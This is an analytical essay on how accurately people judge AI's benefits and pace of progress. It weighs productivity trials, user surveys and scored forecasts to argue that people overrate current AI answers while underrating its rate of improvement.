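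But developers choose which tasks to hold back according to how much time they *expect* AI to save, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. The size of the bias therefore depends partly on the accuracy of the beliefs the trial was meant to test. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. Developers' expectations thus seem to have been informative, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have raised the average.

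The second trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing something else and found it hard to say how long a task had taken, so their times with AI are uncertain.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The update also doesn't report how much time developers felt they saved on average, to compare with the measured saving. If the ten returning developers still felt that AI saved them about 20%, that belief would be close to the new estimate of 18%. Their calibration would have improved because the tools got better while their belief stayed the same.

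### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, respondents gave a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

The two answers can differ because people use AI for tasks they would never have done without it. METR imagines an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. Adding the 36 hours of other work, the same week would take 156 hours without AI, so the academic appears to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website isn't very useful, the week's work is hardly more valuable than it would have been without AI.

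METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains why time saved on the tasks people give to AI can overstate their overall gain. Epoch AI treats its estimates of engineers' time savings as an upper bound because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports on a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code but didn't release proportionally more new software. A developer who judges the benefit by the amount of code written could overestimate it.

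METR had no measured gains to compare with the survey answers, but it found some reasons to doubt them. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, and may have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

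The survey is not representative of technical workers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer a long questionnaire.

Respondents also estimated how much AI had added to the value of their work a year earlier, in March 2025. The median was 1.3 times. This matches the forecast by developers in the first trial, who expected AI to cut their time by 24%, making them about 1.3 times as fast. But they took 19% longer with AI, which made them about 0.84 times as fast. The survey covered different people, many of them in other kinds of work, so they could have been right about their own gains. Still, their answers show no sign that people in general have lowered their opinion of early-2025 tools.

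### Expecting to save 56 seconds and saving eight

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people misjudge the benefit of AI on much simpler tasks, in three preregistered studies with a total of 2,691 US adults. The 24 tasks came in easy and harder versions, such as naming one Olympic medalist or five, and all took less than five minutes by hand. The AI was GPT-4o, in a chat window on the survey page.

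In the main study, 600 people predicted how long tasks would take with and without AI. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, each randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot.

| | Average prediction | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People overestimated the time AI saved them by 48.2 seconds, mostly because they underestimated how long the tasks took with AI, by 42.9 seconds. They overestimated the time without AI by only 5.3 seconds. The actual saving was small enough to be due to chance, and on the easy tasks people were ten seconds slower with AI.

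The error was much larger for AI help than for human help. Another group expected to save only about 11 seconds with help from a highly intelligent participant.

People who used AI reported 0.62 points less mental effort on a seven-point scale than people who worked alone, a smaller difference than the predicted 0.90. Yu and colleagues point out that mental load and how pleasant an experience is can affect people's sense of time. This might help explain why METR's developers thought AI had made them faster, but neither study tested the idea.

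Yu and colleagues used mostly separate groups for predicting and doing the tasks, though 307 people took part in both. They did this so that making a prediction wouldn't influence how people worked, and doing a task wouldn't make its duration easier to predict. But this means the study can compare only averages, so it can't show how wrong any individual was, how many people overestimated the saving, or whether those who expected to save the most did. A few very optimistic predictions could also have raised the average prediction. METR's first trial provides more information about individuals because the same developers made forecasts and did the work.

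### Using AI and wanting to use it again

In another of the three studies, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks, although a separate group had said they would prefer to use it on only 33%. On the easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. But the second group only said what they would prefer. Some of the difference may come from the first group having a chatbot directly below the answer box, and some people may have tried it out of curiosity.

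The last study tested whether experience corrects people's beliefs about time. The 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, did two tasks alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The questionnaire group used AI about as often as the group that had worked alone, so the difference arose because using AI led people to use it more.

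Participants then rated how far they agreed that the tasks were faster to do without AI. They generally agreed, which was correct on average. But those who had started with AI agreed about a third of a point less on a seven-point scale, so two tasks with AI had made people's beliefs slightly less accurate. The researchers didn't ask for estimates in seconds, so the size of this error can't be compared with the 48 seconds in the main study. They also asked immediately afterward, and people may have carried on with the method they had just used.

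Unlike the people who learned to correct an AI's overconfidence, these participants got no feedback on how long each task would have taken the other way, so they had little to learn from.

### Friction, simple tasks and newer tools

Much of the time people lost in Yu and colleagues' study went into using the chat window. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, longer than the 37.6 seconds spent on the response. Even copying and pasting the instructions took longer than doing some tasks by hand. The people assigned to AI also had to send at least one prompt, even when they already knew the answer, as they might for 27 + 56. An AI built into the program people already work in could avoid most of this.

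Using a chatbot does require writing a prompt, though, so the measured benefit should account for that time. People making predictions may have considered only how fast the AI answers. They may also have imagined a more convenient tool than the one tested, in which case the study overstates how badly they would judge their own tools. Under either explanation, a person who uses a chatbot to save time can still end up losing it.

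The tasks are a more serious limit. A task that takes a minute by hand leaves little time to save, and typing even a short prompt can use it up. On a job that takes a day by hand, half a minute of typing hardly matters, and AI could save more time than people expect. METR's developers did longer and harder work, but on projects where they were already experts. Neither study tested people on work they couldn't do without AI, where the benefit might be largest and the time needed without AI would be hardest for people to estimate.

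Both studies also used models that were behind the frontier by the time they were published or soon after. Yu and colleagues released their results in May 2026 but tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. The 19% slowdown and the 7.5-second saving are therefore poor guides to what people gain from current tools.

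METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks they wanted to use AI for. But the result measures one model's advantage over another, so it can't be used to check how much time people think they save compared with working without AI.

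In the same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up a whole company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, or 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. The evidence included staff surveys and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A company's progress depends on more than how fast its employees work, so the estimate can't confirm or refute the gains individual employees feel.

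The objections do little to change the direction of the error in the two studies. Experienced developers and members of the public both expected AI to save far more time than it did, and using it did little or nothing to correct them. The same beliefs may be accurate, or even too low, for newer models, but users still can't see how long a task would have taken without AI. Asking people how much they gained therefore can't replace a trial. Trials that require some work without AI are becoming harder to run because the people who believe they benefit most from AI are the least willing to take part.

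## Surveys and forecasts that follow beliefs over months and years

Surveys can track people's beliefs about AI for longer than trials that require participants to give it up, which eventually run out of volunteers. A panel study surveys the same people each time, so it can show who changed their mind, while surveys that draw a new sample each time can track only the average.

Panels lose members, and this can look like a change of belief. Suppose ten panel members think a chatbot is right 90% of the time and another ten think it is right 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. If six of the doubters stop using the chatbot and don't answer the next survey, the average rises to 79%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

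### Three surveys on one campus

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. Some people dropped out and others joined, so the waves are closer to three small surveys of one campus than to a panel. Women made up 33% of the second wave and 61% of the third.

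Each wave included the same four problems. They ranged from finding 20% of 150 to working out how a business with limited resources could earn the most profit. Respondents submitted an answer to each problem and said whether they had asked ChatGPT. Those who had were supposed to say whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The profit problem produced the widest difference between confidence and results:

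| Wave | Thought the solution was correct | Submitted answers that were correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 50.0% (10 of 20) | +13.6 points |
| 2 | 81.3% | 46.7% (7 of 15) | +34.6 points |
| 3 | 93.8% | 47.8% (11 of 23) | +46.0 points |

The 47.8% is the participants' accuracy, not ChatGPT's. The researchers marked the answers people submitted, and a participant could have copied a wrong reply, misread a right one or never asked ChatGPT. In the third wave, 14 of 22 people said they had asked it about this problem. Since 12 answers were wrong and at most nine people hadn't asked, at least three people got it wrong after asking. The study can't show whether they or ChatGPT made the mistake. The 46 points therefore measure people's overconfidence in the answers they submitted, some of them produced with AI, rather than how much they overestimate the AI.

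The two percentages also describe different groups. With 23 respondents at most, 93.8% can only mean 15 people out of 16, while all 23 submitted an answer. Of those 16, 69% were right if they included everyone who was right, and only 25% if they included everyone who was wrong, so the group was overconfident by somewhere between 25 and 69 points. It is also unclear whose solution people were judging. In the first wave, nobody had asked ChatGPT about the easiest problem, yet 80% of those who answered the question thought "the solution" was correct.

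One of the paper's tables gives third-wave accuracy as 13.0% and the difference as 80.8 points, which contradicts the count of 11 correct answers out of 23.

Confidence rose from wave to wave while accuracy stayed about the same, and Hümmer and colleagues conclude that experience alone did not improve people's calibration. But the rise was from 7 of 11 people to 15 of 16, in groups that only partly overlapped, and a change of that size could be due to chance. The researchers ran no significance tests and call their findings exploratory.

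The questionnaire also asked about AI's results in general. The share of respondents who thought AI's results on simple problems were all correct rose from 22% to 48% between the first and third waves. For complex problems, it went from 5% to 18% and back to 5%. Unlike the answers about the profit problem, these are beliefs about AI. But the researchers didn't measure how often AI was right on simple or complex problems, so we can't tell whether respondents were becoming better informed or more credulous.

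### What people explain in their own words

Ratings also don't show why a belief changed. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, used a qualitative survey to collect 27 people's own accounts of what they did and thought as they used My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks. Participants' trust changed as they adjusted their expectations, learned to write better prompts and became more deliberate about when to rely on the chatbot.

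Each of those adjustments can change how often a person gets correct answers. Writing better prompts changes the configuration, and no longer asking about the news changes the task mix. A user could therefore give the same trust rating every week while her share of correct answers rises from 60% to 80%. A researcher who looked only at the ratings could wrongly conclude that she had not learned to use the chatbot better.

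People's trust in My AI also depended on privacy concerns and on how much they trusted Snapchat, so a data leak could lower their trust scores without changing how accurate they thought the chatbot was.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found a similar problem with percentages. They asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as plausible fact. One participant reported trusting ChatGPT's information 100% when mistakes were acceptable and 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct. The stakes don't change how often an answer is right, so these can't both be estimates of accuracy on the same questions. The percentages probably combined a belief about accuracy with a decision about how much to check, although this person's important questions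 may have been harder.

Of those who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Unchanged trust might mean a person ignored the errors or had already expected them. Most participants (82%) already knew about hallucinations, and one had been very skeptical from the start. Readers can tell these cases apart only from the written comments.

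The survey included an example of a hallucination, and two participants wrote that seeing it had lowered their trust in AI. This matters little in a survey that people answer once. In a panel, it would affect their answers in later waves, and their beliefs would no longer represent those of users who had never taken part.

### Two groups that agree about the present

Large surveys can represent a whole country, but their questions are usually about AI in general. In August 2026, Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff.

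The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but expected very different things of the next few years:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working hours they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
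| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The two groups' agreement about the present doesn't show that they are right, because both could be making the same error. Suppose both think AI can correctly complete 60% of a certain set of office tasks, and a test shows that it completes 85%. Both underestimate it by 25 percentage points, but comparing their answers with each other wouldn't reveal this. The survey included no such test, so it measures how much the two groups' beliefs differ but not how accurate they are.

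Disagreement is slightly more informative, because the groups can't both be right about 2030. But the percentages in the first row are shares of people, not probabilities. The 91% could include both people who are certain of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and people who think it is barely more likely than not. So the staff might be much less confident, on average, than the figure suggests.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. According to the Korean summary, the researchers think the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, but not in their theories of how it affects jobs. The staff's larger time savings fit this explanation, but they are self-reported, and people in METR's first trial wrongly felt that AI had sped them up.

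Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI and benefits if customers and investors expect AI to improve quickly. Its staff chose to work at a company built on that expectation, so they may overrate its products. But they also use AI intensively and know how it is developing, so they may be better informed. Only the outcome in 2030 can show which of these matters more.

### What workers report and what the records show

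Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, one of its regular reports on how people use its model Claude, compared survey answers with usage records. Respondents estimated how much of their work AI could do. Their estimates were systematically higher than "observed exposure", which measures how much of the work in each occupation people currently use AI for, not how much AI could do.

The respondents could still be right about AI, because they said what it can do, while the records measure what people use it for. A bookkeeper might correctly say that AI could do 60% of her tasks but use it for only 20%, because she isn't allowed to upload her clients' accounts or because she enjoys the work. Anthropic gives two further explanations. An occupation's figure covers tasks that some people in the occupation never do, and the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more.

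The estimates were lower than "theoretical exposure", an upper limit on what AI could do in an occupation. They fell between a measure that understates AI's actual capability and one that overstates it, so they could be much too high or much too low.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) supports this caution without relying on an AI company's records. It uses a nationally representative US survey that links people's use of AI to detailed occupations and tasks. It found that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share, and that in most occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers do so. An average for all bookkeepers is therefore weak evidence of whether one bookkeeper's estimate is right.

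The Economic Index survey also asked about the following year, and over 35% of respondents predicted that AI would be able to do most of their work by then. People in jobs as different as software engineering and construction management expected about the same increase in the share of their work that AI could do. This is a little suspicious because AI has improved unevenly across different kinds of work. People may be applying a general impression of AI's progress to their own jobs instead of judging from what they have seen it do there.

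### Opinions that hardly move

Researchers have to ask the same question repeatedly to find out whether beliefs keep pace with AI. The polling company Ipsos has surveyed people in many countries about AI every year since 2022. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* presents the results up to 2025, when Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very likely to change how I do my job within five years | 21% | 22% |
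| AI is very likely to replace my job within five years | 11% | 11% |
| AI is not likely to replace my job within five years | 56% | 56% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 55% | 59% |

The answers about jobs barely changed, although developers released the first reasoning models between the two surveys. This looks like the poor resolution that Lee and See described. But whether AI will replace someone's job also depends on employers, unions and the law, so a person could notice every improvement in AI and still give the same answer. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. The set of countries varied over the years too, which makes small changes harder to interpret.

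None of these questions has a correct answer yet, and the one about benefits and drawbacks may never have one. The same is true of much of the largest survey so far. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov, and it plans to repeat the survey regularly to track how attitudes change as AI improves. Sampling error in the national averages will be tiny with a sample that large. But to measure user calibration, the survey would also need questions whose answers researchers can check, such as how many of 100 described tasks a named chatbot would complete correctly.

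### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If someone predicts that the best AI will score 32% on a test by a certain date and it scores 94%, the prediction was 62 points too low. This error is much like the signed gap, except that the AI's accuracy is measured after the belief is recorded.

The most systematic source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asks AI experts, the public and *superforecasters* (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) to forecast specific milestones. Stanford HAI reports that across 68 forecasts, the experts consistently expected faster progress than the public. On questions about AI's capabilities, the public agreed with the experts only 9% of the time. When the two groups differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

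The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts from LEAP and other sources, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
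| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was further off than the table shows. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most of what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

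Todd thinks his errors came partly from how he read test scores. When a score is low, steady progress tends to double it at regular intervals, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. After a rise from 2% to 4%, someone who expects 2 more points in each later period will predict 12% after four periods, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 64%. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster trend continued.

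The error was largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. If the solution holds up, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would get. One event can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since things with a 7% chance sometimes happen. But bad luck is a poor explanation when most forecasters miss in the same direction on many questions.

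The mathematics result also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's question about a Nobel-level discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so two respondents who agree on all the facts could disagree about whether AI has already done something of that standard. Good forecasting questions avoid this problem by stating in advance what will count.

### How the choice of questions affects the score

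Other reviews of AI forecasts have reached less one-sided conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of its 12 predictions had been settled. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four all overestimated AI, such as the prediction that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

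The two results are compatible, because extreme predictions attract more attention. A site that collects prominent predictions will therefore find mostly overestimates, and five cases are far too few to support a general conclusion. LEAP asked everyone the same questions before the outcomes were known, so its results depend less on which forecasts attracted attention. However, Todd added other forecasts after the outcomes were known, and he may have been more likely to remember the striking misses.

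Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored a scenario they had helped to write, *AI 2027*, in which AI advances extremely fast. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. Their result varied with the type of question:

- They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
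- They had predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.
- In a separate survey, forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%. The same survey's forecasts of AI companies' combined revenue were only about half the real figure.

A scorer who used only the programming test would conclude that people had overestimated AI, while one who used only revenue would conclude that they had underestimated it. The result also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction, but 75% when they averaged over individual predictions.

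Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also biases the results toward underestimates. Todd published his scores in October 2026, when several forecasts for the end of that year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. Similarly, the researchers' median estimate of 2054 could prove too late at any time, whereas a forecast of 2028 can't prove too early until 2028 has passed.

This bias can't explain all of Todd's results. FrontierMath scores had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, a year before the deadline for his forecast of 32%, and later rose to nearly three times that forecast. The deadline for forecasting the share of work tasks done with AI had passed, and the typical forecast was also too low. The timing does make the revenue result less impressive. It also means that Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies, which he suspects was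 too high, couldn't yet be counted as wrong.

Test scores may also be a poor measure of what AI can do in practice. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025. People who underestimated AI's test scores may therefore have been roughly right about its practical effects so far.

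In mathematics, however, test scores were a good guide to whether AI could do original work. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving FrontierMath problems, whose answers are known, and having new ideas, but AI solved hundreds of open problems within weeks of scoring 94% on the test. Forecasters who had discounted the test as artificial would have been even further off than Todd.

### Overrating answers and underrating progress

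Forecasters mostly underestimated AI, while people who read GPT-3.5's explanations, relied on a chatbot to save them time or submitted answers to a profit problem overestimated it. These findings can all be true, because someone can overestimate how good a system is now and still underestimate how fast it is improving.

Suppose a user thinks a chatbot gets 75% of her questions right, when it gets 60%. She expects it to reach 80% in two years, and it reaches 95%:

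| | Now | In two years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes or expects | 75% | 80% | +5 points |
| Actual accuracy | 60% | 95% | +35 points |
| Difference | +15 points | −15 points | |

She overestimates today's chatbot by 15 points and underestimates the future one by the same amount. If she never revises her forecast, her signed gap will change from positive to negative without any new mistake on her part. The same would happen to people who rate almost any AI at around 70%, as some participants in the experiments with fixed systems may have done.

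The two kinds of study also refer to different systems. Todd's outcomes come from the best model available, often at settings few people pay for, while 66% of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed used a free version. Someone who sees a free chatbot make mistakes can judge it accurately and still be surprised by news of what the best models can do. Users who move on to harder tasks can also miss part of the improvement, as in the paralegal's example.

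The findings also come from different people. LEAP's experts didn't judge GPT-3.5's explanations, and the participants in that experiment weren't asked to forecast FrontierMath scores. Anthropic's survey came closest to combining the two, since it asked the same people about AI today and in 2030, but it didn't measure accuracy. A study could do both by asking people how many of a fixed set of tasks a named chatbot can complete now and how many its successor will complete in a year. Researchers would grade the current chatbot's answers that week and its successor's a year later. They could then see whether people who overrate today's answers also underrate the next year's progress.
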